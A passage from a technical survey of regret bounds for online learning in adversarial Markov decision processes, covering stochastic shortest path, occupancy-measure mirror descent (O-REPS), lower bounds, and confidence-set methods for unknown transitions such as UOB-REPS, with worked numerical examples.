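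Importance weighting requires the probability of each observation, which is hard to calculate when the policy comes from random perturbations. The learner estimates the inverse of this probability by simulation. In each try, it draws new random perturbations, computes the resulting policy and simulates it. It counts the tries until the same state-action pair comes up again, including the last. If the pair has probability $p$, the count is $1/p$ on average, so the learner multiplies the observed cost by the count. The simulation uses no real steps because the learner knows the transition law.

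Much of the difficulty comes from the opponent. If the costs come from fixed distributions instead, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret grows only as log T in every communicating process, even though the learner does not know the transition law at the start. The constant in front of log T depends on the process, so the result applies to very long runs of one process and is not a worst-case bound.

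### Episodes that end at a goal

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the process restarts only when the learner reaches a goal state. For example, a driver makes the same trip every day, but the traffic changes from day to day and how long the trip takes depends on the route. The opponent again fixes one cost function per episode. A bad policy may never reach the goal, whereas in the usual episodic problem its total cost is at most H. The benchmark therefore includes only "proper" policies, which reach the goal with probability 1 from every state.

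Even a proper policy can take a very long time to reach the goal. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs*, give the example of a chain of S states in which one action leads forward and all others lead back to the start. The shortest trip takes S steps, but a learner that picks actions uniformly at random, as standard algorithms do at first, needs more than $A^S$ on average. With 10 states and 5 actions, the average is about 12 million steps instead of 10.

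Rosenberg and Mansour therefore restrict the learner to policies with a limited expected time to the goal. Here D is the expected time to the goal from the worst starting state under the fastest policy. If every cost is at least $c_{\min}>0$, the best policy in hindsight has total cost at most DK, because the fastest policy does. The best policy also incurs a cost of at least $c_{\min}$ per step, so its expected time is at most $D/c_{\min}$, and they use this bound as the limit.

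A much lower limit could exclude the best policy. Suppose the learner has one state and two actions. The fast action takes 10 steps on average to reach the goal and costs 1 per step, so a trip costs 10. The slow action takes 500 steps on average, so a trip costs 5 if each step costs 0.01, but 15 if each step costs 0.03. The learner cannot know in advance which cost the opponent will choose.

With known transitions and full information, Rosenberg and Mansour obtain regret of order $(D/c_{\min})\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. If some costs may be zero, the learner can treat every cost as at least about $K^{-1/4}$, which gives regret of order $K^{3/4}$.

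*Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarial Costs and Known Transition* (Chen, Luo and Wei, 2020) removed the dependence on $c_{\min}$ by proving regret of order $\sqrt{DT_\star K}$, where $T_\star$ is the expected time that the best policy in hindsight takes to reach the goal. The proof uses the fact that this policy's total cost is at most $DK$, although its length would allow a cost of up to $T_\star K$. If $D$ is 10, $T_\star$ is 500, $c_{\min}$ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 episodes, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the old bound is about 100,000, which is as large as $DK$, and the new one is about 7,100.

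Since the learner does not know $T_\star$, it runs about $\log_2 K$ copies of the algorithm with limits that double from one copy to the next, and combines them with an expert algorithm. With bandit feedback, Chen and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{DT_\star SAK}$, but the learner must know $T_\star$ or a good upper bound on it. They also prove lower bounds for both kinds of feedback that match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors.

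The factor $T_\star$ does not appear in the best bounds for costs that are drawn afresh at every visit. It appears here because an opponent can keep a cost fixed for a whole episode. Suppose a policy spends 100 steps in one state, where the cost is 0 or 1 with equal chances. With a new coin toss at every step, the total cost has a standard deviation of 5, but with one toss for the whole episode it is 50. With the larger deviation, the learner needs many more episodes to tell two policies apart.

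For unknown transitions with full information, Rosenberg and Mansour proved a regret bound of order $(DS/c_{\min})\sqrt{AK}$. Chen and Luo (2021), in *Finding the Stochastic Shortest Path with Low Regret*, improved this bound and gave the first one for unknown transitions with bandit feedback. The table gives the rates, omitting logarithmic factors.

| | Known transitions | Unknown transitions |
|---|---|---|
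| Full information | $\sqrt{DT_\star K}$ | $\sqrt{S^2A\,DT_\star K}$ |
| Bandit feedback | $\sqrt{DT_\star SAK}$ | $\sqrt{S^3A^2\,DT_\star K}$ |

With known transitions and full information, the best regret contains a factor $\sqrt{\log(SA)}$ in the worst case. In *Stochastic Shortest Path with Sparse Adversarial Costs*, Johnson, Rumi and colleagues (2025) reduce this factor to $\sqrt{\log M}$, apart from a logarithm of $T_\star$, if at most M state-action pairs have a nonzero cost in any episode, as when only a few roads have traffic jams. With 10,000 pairs and M = 10, that halves the factor. Sparse costs help much less if the learner does not know the transitions. Johnson and colleagues prove that regret must then be of order at least $D\sqrt{SAK}$, even if only one pair has a cost in each episode.

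## How does the problem become linear optimisation over visit probabilities?

In the standard episodic problem, the learner can choose its probability of visiting each state-action pair and then work out which policy produces those probabilities. The problem then has no states, and the expected cost is a linear function of the learner's choice. The method requires a known transition law, which this section assumes.

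### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is a vector $q^\pi$ whose entry $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there during an episode.

In a two-day version of the workshop, the machine is always worn on day 1. Running it leaves it worn, and repairing it makes it good on day 2 with probability 0.4. There are three states: worn on day 1, good on day 2 and worn on day 2. If the owner always chooses each action with probability 0.5, the machine is good on day 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The occupancy measure is then 0.5 for each action on day 1, 0.1 for each action with a good machine on day 2, and 0.4 for each action with a worn machine on day 2.

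The entries of an occupancy measure must agree with each other. If $s_1$ is the starting state, they satisfy

$$\sum_a q(s_1,a)=1,\qquad \sum_a q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a')\ \text{ for every later state } s,\qquad q\ge 0.$$

The middle condition is a flow constraint: the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the previous layer. Conversely, every vector that meets these conditions is the occupancy measure of the policy

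$$\pi_q(a\mid s)=\frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the learner never reaches that state, so its choice there doesn't matter. The conditions are linear, so the vectors that satisfy them form a polytope, a higher-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

The expected cost of an episode is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of visiting the pair times its cost. This is the inner product $\langle q,c_k\rangle=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)c_k(s,a)$, and the regret becomes

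$$R_K=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K\langle q_k,c_k\rangle\Big]-\min_q\sum_{k=1}^K\langle q,c_k\rangle.$$

This is online linear optimisation: in each round the learner picks a point in a fixed set, and the opponent picks a linear cost.

The expected cost isn't linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose the owner repairs the machine with probability $x$ on day 1 and, if it is then good, repairs it again with probability $y$ on day 2. The second repair costs 1, so it adds $0.4xy$ to the expected cost. This is 0.4 for an owner who always repairs and 0 for one who never repairs. Averaging their action probabilities gives $x=y=1/2$ and a cost of 0.1, while averaging their occupancy measures gives 0.2, the average of the two costs.

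Guan and colleagues describe the same idea for a process that never restarts. Here $q(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time the process spends on the pair $(s,a)$, and the flow constraint requires the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The learner must also keep $q$ from changing quickly, for the same reason as in MDP-E.

### Mirror descent

The learner could still keep one weight for every deterministic policy, but this does not use the linear structure. Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, studied problems such as choosing a route through a network, where a route's cost is the sum of its links' costs. They proved that for some sets of choices, exponential weights with one weight per choice has regret of a higher order than necessary, whatever its learning rate.

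The better method is mirror descent. It starts from a convex function $F$ and measures the distance between two points by the Bregman divergence

$$D_F(q,q')=F(q)-F(q')-\langle q-q',\nabla F(q')\rangle,$$

which is the gap between $F(q)$ and the linear approximation to $F$ made at $q'$. After each round the learner solves

$$q_{k+1}=\arg\min_q\ \big\{\eta\langle q,c_k\rangle+D_F(q,q_k)\big\}$$

over the allowed set. The inner product draws it towards points that would have been cheap in the last round, and the divergence keeps it near its previous choice. If $F$ is half the squared length of the vector, this is ordinary gradient descent.

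For probabilities, a better choice is the negative entropy $F(q)=\sum_{s,a}\big(q(s,a)\ln q(s,a)-q(s,a)\big)$. The divergence is then the relative entropy,

$$D(q\|q')=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\ln\frac{q(s,a)}{q'(s,a)}-\sum_{s,a}\big(q(s,a)-q'(s,a)\big).$$

With a single state, this version of mirror descent is exactly exponential weights.

A closely related method, follow-the-regularised-leader, minimises $\eta\langle q,c_1+\dots+c_k\rangle+F(q)$, using all past costs at once. Because the constraints are equations and no entry of $q$ ever reaches zero, it makes the same choices as mirror descent if mirror descent starts from the point where $F$ is smallest.

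### O-REPS

In *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Zimin and Neu (2013) applied mirror descent with relative entropy to occupancy measures. They called the algorithm O-REPS, after REPS, an earlier reinforcement learning method that limits the relative entropy between successive policies with a constraint instead of a penalty. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) points out that Zimin and Neu's guarantee implies that REPS converges to the optimal policy when the costs never change.

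The learner can carry out each update in two steps:

1. It multiplies each entry by a factor that depends on the pair's own cost, giving $\tilde q_{k+1}(s,a)=q_k(s,a)\,e^{-\eta c_k(s,a)}$.
2. It projects the result back onto the polytope by choosing the occupancy measure $q_{k+1}$ that minimises $D(q\|\tilde q_{k+1})$.

The projection has SA unknowns, but an equivalent problem has only one unknown $v(s)$ per state. The solution has the form

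$$q_{k+1}(s,a)=\frac{q_k(s,a)}{Z_h(v)}\exp\Big(v(s)-\eta c_k(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big),$$

where $h$ is the layer of $s$, and $Z_h(v)$ makes the entries in that layer add up to 1. The values $v$ are zero at the starting state and after the last layer, and the learner finds the others by minimising $\sum_h\ln Z_h(v)$. This problem is convex and has no constraints, so standard solvers can handle it.

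Each $v(s)$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the flow constraint at $s$, which acts as a price on reaching that state. The policy that results is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\exp\Big(-\eta c_k(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big).$$

MDP-E's update has the same form, with $v$ equal to $\eta$ times the value function of the current policy. The two algorithms differ only in how they compute $v$.

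### One update in the two-day workshop

Suppose the owner has been choosing at random. In this episode, running the worn machine on day 1 costs 0.5 and repairing it costs 0.6. On day 2 a large order is due, so a worn machine costs 1 whatever the owner does. A good machine costs 0 to run and 1 to repair. The table shows one update with $\eta=1$, a learning rate large enough to make the changes visible.

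| State and action | Cost | $q_k$ | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, worn, run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.470 |
| Day 1, worn, repair | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.530 |
| Day 2, good, run | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| Day 2, good, repair | 1 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| Day 2, worn, run | 1 | 0.4 | 0.147 | 0.394 |
| Day 2, worn, repair | 1 | 0.4 | 0.147 | 0.394 |

After step 1 the entries are not an occupancy measure, and rescaling each day's entries to add up to 1 would not make them one. The rescaled entries would give the good state a share of 0.317 on day 2, but their repair probability on day 1 would be 0.475, which makes the machine good on day 2 with probability only 0.19.

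The projection resolves this by changing both days. Adding a constant to all the values in a layer has no effect, so only the difference between the two values on day 2 matters, and the convex problem has a single unknown. Its solution is $v(\text{worn})-v(\text{good})=0.547$. A repair reduces the chance of a worn machine by 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 0.547 = 0.219 to its exponent. This outweighs its extra cost of 0.1, and the probability of a repair rises to 0.530, although step 1 had made repairing less likely than running.

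The same episode's expected cost falls from 1.45 to 1.40. Using the random policy's Q-function, as MDP-E does, would have given a repair probability of 0.525.

### The regret bounds

With full information, Zimin and Neu prove

$$R_K\le 2H\sqrt{K\ln\frac{SA}{H}}.$$

The number SA/H is the average number of state-action pairs in a layer. The proof starts from the definition of $\tilde q_{k+1}$, which gives, for any occupancy measure $q$,

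$$\eta\langle q_k-q,c_k\rangle=D(q\|q_k)-D(q\|\tilde q_{k+1})+D(q_k\|\tilde q_{k+1}).$$

Projecting onto a convex set never increases the divergence from a point in that set, so $D(q\|q_{k+1})\le D(q\|\tilde q_{k+1})$. Making this replacement and summing over the episodes cancels all but the first of the $D(q\|q_k)$ terms. Each remaining term $D(q_k\|\tilde q_{k+1})$ is at most $\eta^2\sum_{s,a}q_k(s,a)c_k(s,a)^2$. Hence

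$$R_K\le\frac{D(q\|q_1)}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{s,a}q_k(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)^2.$$

The entries of $q_k$ sum to 1 in each layer, so the double sum is at most $HK$. The entropy of a distribution over $n$ outcomes is at most $\ln n$, and summing this over the layers gives $D(q\|q_1)\le H\ln(SA/H)$. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(SA/H)/K}$ gives the bound.

The limit on $D(q\|q_1)$ requires the learner to start from the occupancy measure with the largest entropy. Zimin and Neu start from the uniform policy, for which the limit can fail. In the earlier example with 10 steps and 5 actions, only one action at each of the first nine steps leads towards a particular final state. With one dead-end state in each later layer, there are 19 states and $H\ln(SA/H)$ is 22.5. But the uniform policy reaches the final state so rarely that the divergence of the policy that goes there is 88.5. The learner can avoid this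 problem by starting from the minimiser of $F$, as Audibert and colleagues do in mirror descent. It can find that point by projecting a vector of ones onto the polytope.

With bandit feedback, the learner uses importance weighting and divides the cost of each visited pair by $q_k(s,a)$, which it can compute exactly because it knows the transition law. The same argument applies with these estimates in place of $c_k$. As in the analysis of Exp3, very large estimates are rare enough that the double sum is at most SAK on average, and the best learning rate gives

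$$R_K\le 2\sqrt{HSAK\ln\frac{SA}{H}}.$$

MDP-Exp3 needed every policy to visit every state often enough. O-REPS doesn't, because the small $q_k$ of a rarely visited state-action pair offsets its large cost estimate.

For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 4,000 with full information (4% of the largest possible total cost) and about 28,000 with bandit feedback.

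### How much better could an algorithm do?

With bandit feedback, no algorithm can improve this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Suppose the first state sends the learner at random to one of about S/H chains, and each chain consists of H bandit problems with A actions. The learner then faces about S separate bandit problems of about KH/S rounds each. Their regrets add up, as in the ring example, to order $\sqrt{HSAK}$. Zimin and Neu give a lower bound of $0.04\sqrt{HSAK}$ from chains of this kind.

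For full information they also stated a lower bound of $0.03H\sqrt{K\log(SA)}$, but this cannot hold for every number of states. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, found the correct form,

$$\sqrt{H^2K\,\min\{H\log A,\ \log(SA/H)\}},$$

up to a constant. Their hard example begins with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf, and each leaf then continues as a chain to the end of the episode. The opponent spreads one cost of up to order H along each chain. Choosing a leaf is then an experts problem with as many experts as there are leaves. The number of states limits the number of leaves, and so does the number of steps, because a tree of depth $n$ has only $A^n$ leaves.

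O-REPS matches this bound when $\log(SA/H)\le H\log A$. With 10 steps and 5 actions, the condition holds for up to about 20 million states. For larger state spaces, an algorithm from the same paper with regret of order $\sqrt{H^3K\log A}$ is optimal.

### Comparison with one learner per state

That algorithm, VOPO, keeps an expert algorithm in every state, as MDP-E does. In the episodic setting, MDP-E would have regret of order $H^2\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms. The table compares O-REPS with the best bounds for methods of this kind.

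| | O-REPS | One learner per state |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | $H\sqrt{K\log(SA/H)}$ | $\sqrt{H^3K\log A}$ |
| Bandit feedback, without logarithms | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | $\sqrt{HS(H+A)K}$ |
| Work per episode | a convex problem with about S unknowns | one backward pass through the layers |

The bandit bound in the last column comes from *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026). In the example with 100 states, the O-REPS bound is smaller by a factor of about 2 with full information and 1.7 with bandit feedback, ignoring constants.

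Schlisselberg and colleagues trace the gap under full information to the learning rate. Suppose the first H/2 steps are separate experts problems, and one decision halfway through fixes the costs of all the remaining steps. Learning slowly on the separate problems adds regret of order $H/\eta$, and overreacting on the halfway decision adds order $\eta H^2K$. If all states share one learning rate, the sum is at least of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$, so they suggest that different states may need different rates.

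O-REPS also has a single learning rate, but its penalty grows in proportion to the costs a decision affects. If a decision halfway through the episode sends the learner into one of several separate chains, changing the action probabilities there also changes the visit probabilities in every later layer. The relative entropy includes that change once per layer.

The method of Li and Tsuchiya shows how close the two approaches are. Its separate updates together solve a mirror descent problem over occupancy measures, with the penalty

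$$\sum_s q(s)\sum_a\pi_q(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_q(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)},$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability of visiting $s$. This counts changes in the action probabilities and ignores the resulting changes in which states the learner visits. With this penalty the learner can solve the problem one state at a time, from the last layer to the first. In the two-day workshop the repair probability would become 0.537, a little further from 1/2 than the 0.530 of O-REPS.

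Achieving the smaller regret takes more computation. With 5 actions and 100 states spread evenly over 10 layers, a backward pass takes about 4,500 multiplications. An iterative solver for the O-REPS projection needs about that many at every iteration, and its answer is only approximate. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Changing Cost Sequences* (Dick, Gyorgy and Szepesvari, 2014) reduces the problem to online linear optimisation in the same way, and its analysis includes the computation needed for approximate projections.

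### Planning against the worst cost function

Linearity also connects regret to two-player games. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, consider a robot that must cross a building it has already mapped while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors. Each placement of the sensors gives a cost function, which counts how many sensors see each location. The robot knows the set $\mathcal C$ of possible cost functions but not which one the opponent has picked, and it wants the smallest expected cost in the worst case:

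$$z^*=\min_q\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\langle q,c\rangle.$$

McMahan and colleagues write this as a linear program over visit frequencies $q$. The program minimises a number $z$ subject to the flow constraints and $\langle q,c\rangle\le z$ for every $c$ in $\mathcal C$.

The best plan usually has to randomise. If the robot can take one of two routes and the opponent can watch one of them, a robot with a fixed route is always seen, while one that tosses a coin is seen half the time. On a map for a game of laser tag, the opponent could put one sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. The robot's best plan mixed several routes, and the opponent's best plan put 99% of its probability on four of the 32 possible placements.

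A low-regret learner finds such a plan by playing the game repeatedly. Suppose that in each episode the opponent answers $q_k$ with the cost function $c_k$ in $\mathcal C$ that is worst for it. Let $q^*$ be an occupancy measure that achieves $z^*$. Its cost is at most $z^*$ in every episode, so the learner's total cost is at most $Kz^*+R_K$. Now let $\bar q$ be the average of $q_1,\dots,q_K$. For every $c$ in $\mathcal C$,

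$$\langle\bar q,c\rangle=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\langle q_k,c\rangle\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\langle q_k,c_k\rangle\le z^*+\frac{R_K}{K}.$$

The average of points in a polytope is also in the polytope, so $\bar q$ is an occupancy measure, and the learner can compute a policy from it. That policy's worst-case cost is within $R_K/K$ of the best possible.

This opponent reacts to the learner's policy, so it isn't oblivious. The argument still works with full information, because the bound for O-REPS holds for every sequence of cost functions and $q_k$ depends only on the earlier ones. The learner knows $\mathcal C$ and the transition law, so it can also choose the opponent's costs itself and run the episodes as a computation. With 10 steps per episode, 100 states and 5 actions, about 156,000 episodes guarantee a worst-case cost within 0.1 of $z^*$, a margin of 1% of the largest possible cost.

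McMahan and colleagues solve the game with an algorithm that keeps a list of policies and finds the opponent's best mixture of cost functions against that list. It then adds the policy that is best against the mixture, which an ordinary planning method can find, and repeats until the best policy is already on the list. On their path-planning problems, this was at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program directly. They also described the online version, in which the planner faces a new cost function in each game and aims to do as well as the best fixed policy, but left it for later work.

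## What does it cost not to know the transitions?

O-REPS needs the transition law P to determine which occupancy measures are possible and, with bandit feedback, to calculate visit probabilities. A learner that starts out knowing the states, layers and actions but not P must estimate P from its own paths while the opponent changes the costs.

### Optimism and confidence sets

*The adversarial stochastic shortest path problem with unknown transition probabilities* (Neu, Gyorgy and Szepesvari, 2012) gave the first solution, for full information. It uses follow the perturbed leader to handle the costs and optimism to handle the transitions. An optimistic learner plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that its data have not ruled out. It loses nothing if the plan works as well as predicted, and otherwise it gathers data on the transitions it was wrong about.

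To know which laws remain plausible, the learner counts its visits $N(s,a)$ to each pair and the number $M(s,a,s')$ of those visits that led to state $s'$. Its estimate is $\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=M(s,a,s')/\max\{1,N(s,a)\}$. The confidence set $\mathcal P$ contains every law $\hat P$ that satisfies, for all pairs,

$$\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2S_{h+1}\ln(KSA/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}},$$

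where $h$ is the layer of $s$ and $S_{h+1}$ is the number of states in the next layer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true law is in the set throughout the run. The radius contains $\sqrt{S_{h+1}}$ because it adds up a separate error for each possible next state. An estimate of a probability $p$ is typically off by about $\sqrt{p/N}$, and the sum of $\sqrt p$ over all the next states can be as large as $\sqrt{S_{h+1}}$.

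Suppose the workshop owner plans for 10,000 five-day weeks, sets $\delta=0.01$, and has tried to repair a worn machine on 1,000 Tuesdays, succeeding on 400. The radius is 0.26, so the set contains every success probability from 0.27 to 0.53. Four times as many attempts would halve the width of this range. Attempts on other days don't count, because each layer has its own transition probabilities.

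The learner recalculates the set only when the count of some state-action pair has doubled. With 100 states and 5 actions, this happens at most about 10,000 times in a million episodes.

In the algorithm set out in *Refined Analysis of FPL for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Dong, 2020), the learner perturbs the cost totals in each episode as before, but then uses one backward pass to find the policy and the law in $\mathcal P$ that together have the lowest total cost. For each pair, the pass moves as much probability as the radius allows to the next state with the lowest expected future cost, and takes it from the states with the highest.

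Neu and colleagues proved regret of order $HSA\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. Wang and Dong improved this to $HS\sqrt{AK}$ without changing the algorithm. Both proofs compare the learner with an imaginary learner that already knows the current episode's costs, and show that the random numbers make the two behave alike. The original proof compared the distributions of all $SA$ perturbed totals, which can differ by a factor of $e^{\eta SA}$, where $1/\eta$ is the average size of the random numbers. Wang and Dong looked only at the actions the learner takes. Adding one more cost function changes the probability of an action in a given state by a factor of at most $e^{\eta H}$, and so the probability of a whole path by a factor of at most $e^{\eta H^2}$, regardless of the number of states and actions.

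### Mirror descent over all plausible occupancy measures

Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, obtained the same rate by extending O-REPS. Their algorithm, UC-O-REPS, works with occupancy measures over triples, where $q(s,a,s')$ is the probability of visiting $s$, taking action $a$ and moving to $s'$. Such a vector contains a transition law as well as a policy:

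$$P_q(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{q(s,a,s')}{\sum_y q(s,a,y)}.$$

The learner may choose any $q$ that satisfies the flow constraints and has $P_q$ in the confidence set. Multiplying the condition on $P_q$ by its denominator makes it linear in $q$, so the allowed vectors again form a polytope. The learner can therefore run mirror descent as before. Its choice $\hat q_k$ is a plan for episode $k$, and it follows the policy contained in that plan. In the real process, this policy visits the pairs with different probabilities from those in the plan. If $q_k$ is the policy's true occupancy measure in episode $k$ and $q^*$ that of the best fixed policy, the regret is the expected value of

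$$\sum_k\langle q_k-\hat q_k,c_k\rangle+\sum_k\langle\hat q_k-q^*,c_k\rangle.$$

The analysis of O-REPS covers the second sum, which is still of order $H\sqrt{K\ln(SA/H)}$ as long as the confidence set contains the true transition law, because $q^*$ is then one of the allowed points. The extra regret from not knowing the transitions is all in the first sum, the gap between the real and the planned cost of the same policy.

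### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is an identity that expresses this gap through the errors in the transition law. For a policy $\pi$, the true law $P$ and another law $\hat P$, let $W_m$ be the expected cost of an episode in which the first $m$ moves between states follow $P$ and the rest follow $\hat P$. Then $W_0$ is the cost under $\hat P$ and $W_H$ is the cost under $P$.

The episodes behind $W_{m-1}$ and $W_m$ differ only in move $m$. Both reach layer $m$ with the true visit probabilities, and after the move both follow $\hat P$, so their expected future cost is $\hat V^\pi$, the value function of $\pi$ under $\hat P$. Hence

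$$W_m-W_{m-1}=\sum_{s\text{ in layer }m}\sum_a q^{P,\pi}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V^\pi(s').$$

Adding these differences from $m=1$ to H cancels everything on the left except $W_H-W_0$, which gives

$$\langle q^{P,\pi}-q^{\hat P,\pi},c\rangle=\sum_{s,a}q^{P,\pi}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V^\pi(s').$$

In the two-day workshop, suppose the owner repairs the worn machine on day 1 and runs it on day 2 whether or not the repair worked, with the costs in the first table. The owner believes that a repair succeeds with probability 0.2, but the true probability is 0.4. The planned cost is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, and the real cost is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. The lemma gives the same difference of −0.1, because the true probability of a worn machine on day 2 minus the believed one is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and a worn machine costs 0.5 that day.

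To turn the identity into a regret bound, Rosenberg and Mansour measure the error in the law by its total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Since $\hat V^\pi$ is at most H, the $i$-th visit to a pair in layer $h$ adds an error of order $H\sqrt{S_{h+1}/i}$, leaving out logarithms. Over $N$ visits, these errors add up to order $H\sqrt{S_{h+1}N}$. The $S_hA$ pairs in the layer share K visits, so the total for the layer is at most of order $H\sqrt{S_hS_{h+1}AK}$. The sum of $\sqrt{S_hS_{h+1}}$ over all layers is at most S, which gives regret of order

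$$HS\sqrt{AK}.$$

Their explicit regret bound is $15HS\sqrt{AK\ln(KSA/\delta)}$, which holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For $H=10$ steps, $S=100$ states, $A=5$ actions and $\delta=0.01$, the bound falls below the largest possible total cost only after about $K=340$ million episodes.

The total variation bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible alignment between the estimation errors and the value function. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely next states, half with a future cost of 0 and half with 10, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. If the costs are independent of the estimation errors, the learner's estimate of the average future cost is typically off by about 0.04. If the states with a future cost of 10 are exactly those whose probabilities the learner has underestimated, the error is about 0.4, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{100}$,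 the square root of the number of next states. We cannot simply use the smaller figure in the proof, because the learner's plan, and therefore the value function, depends on the same data as the estimates.

### Bandit feedback: dividing by an upper bound

Rosenberg and Mansour left bandit feedback open in that paper because importance weighting divides each observed cost by $q_k(s,a)$, which depends on the unknown transition law. In *Online Stochastic Shortest Path with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition Function* (2019), they divided by the planned probability $\hat q_k(s,a)$ instead. This can make the estimate too high or too low, and in general they could prove only a regret bound of order $H^{3/2}SA^{1/4}K^{3/4}$. If every policy reaches every state with probability at least $\beta>0$, the bound is of order $HS\sqrt{AK}/\beta$.

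*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* removed the assumption about $\beta$ and still achieved $HS\sqrt{AK}$. Its algorithm, UOB-REPS, divides by the "upper occupancy bound", the largest visit probability under any plausible law:

$$u_k(s,a)=\max_{\hat P\in\mathcal P}q^{\hat P,\pi_k}(s,a),\qquad \hat c_k(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{c_k(s,a)}{u_k(s,a)+\gamma}&\text{if the learner visited }(s,a),\\[2mm]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

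The small constant $\gamma$ limits the size of the estimates, which helps the bound hold with high probability. Whenever the true law is in the set, $u_k\ge q_k$, so the estimate is on average at most the true cost. Pairs whose visit probability is uncertain have their costs underestimated on average, so the learner visits them more often, which reduces the uncertainty.

For example, suppose the owner repairs the worn machine on day 1 with probability 0.5, and the plausible success probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.5. The true probability of having a good machine on day 2 is 0.2, and the upper bound is 0.25. If the owner always runs a good machine, at a cost of 0.8 in this episode, the estimate (with $\gamma=0$) is 3.2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.64, a fifth too low. If the planned law had a success probability of 0.3, dividing by the planned visit probability of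 0.15 would give an average of 1.07, a third too high.

The maximum over all laws is easy to compute, because the confidence set restricts each pair's transition probabilities separately. Let $f(x)$ be the largest probability of reaching the target state $s$ from state $x$. It is 1 at $s$ and 0 at the other states of the same layer. For earlier layers, the learner works backwards with

$$f(x)=\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid x)\max_p\sum_{x'}p(x')f(x'),$$

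where $p$ ranges over the plausible next-state probabilities for the pair $(x,a)$. To find the best $p$, it sorts the next states by $f$ and moves as much probability as possible from the lowest to the highest. Suppose three next states have estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1, and $f$ is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The learner moves 0.1 from the first to the third, which raises the sum from 0.35 to 0.43. At the end, $u_k(s,a)=\pi_k(a\mid s)f(s_1)$. The learner needs this bound only for the H pairs it visited in the episode.

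UOB-REPS also needs a tighter confidence set, with a separate range for each next state:

$$|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)|\le2\sqrt{\frac{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\ln(KSA/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\}}}+\frac{14\ln(KSA/\delta)}{3\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\}}.$$

The new set allows only a narrow range of probabilities for unlikely next states. Suppose there are 1,000 states, 5 actions, a million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, and a state-action pair has 10,000 visits and 100 equally likely next states. The old set allows the probability of any one next state to rise from 0.01 to 0.38, while the new set allows at most 0.033. These excesses add up because $u_k$ may use a different transition law for each state. Over the 100 next states, they can total 37 under the old set and 2.3 under the new one. With the old set, the same proof gives only $HS^2\sqrt{AK}$.

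### Four sources of regret

The analysis of UOB-REPS splits the regret into four parts. *B²OMD* (Zhang, 2026) reviews these parts to find where the bound is loose. The rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Part | Formula | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy error | $\sum_k\langle q_k-\hat q_k,c_k\rangle$ | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ |
| Estimator bias at the learner's plan | $\sum_k\langle\hat q_k,c_k-\hat c_k\rangle$ | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ |
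| Mirror descent regret | $\sum_k\langle\hat q_k-q^*,\hat c_k\rangle$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ |
| Estimator bias at the best policy | $\sum_k\langle q^*,\hat c_k-c_k\rangle$ | at most 0 on average |

The last part does not worsen the regret rate because the estimates are too low on average. The mirror descent regret has the same rate as O-REPS with known transitions, since $\hat q_k\le u_k$ limits the effect of the rare large estimates.

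The low estimates do cause regret at the learner's own plan. With $\gamma=0$, the average estimate is $c_kq_k/u_k$, so each pair contributes at most

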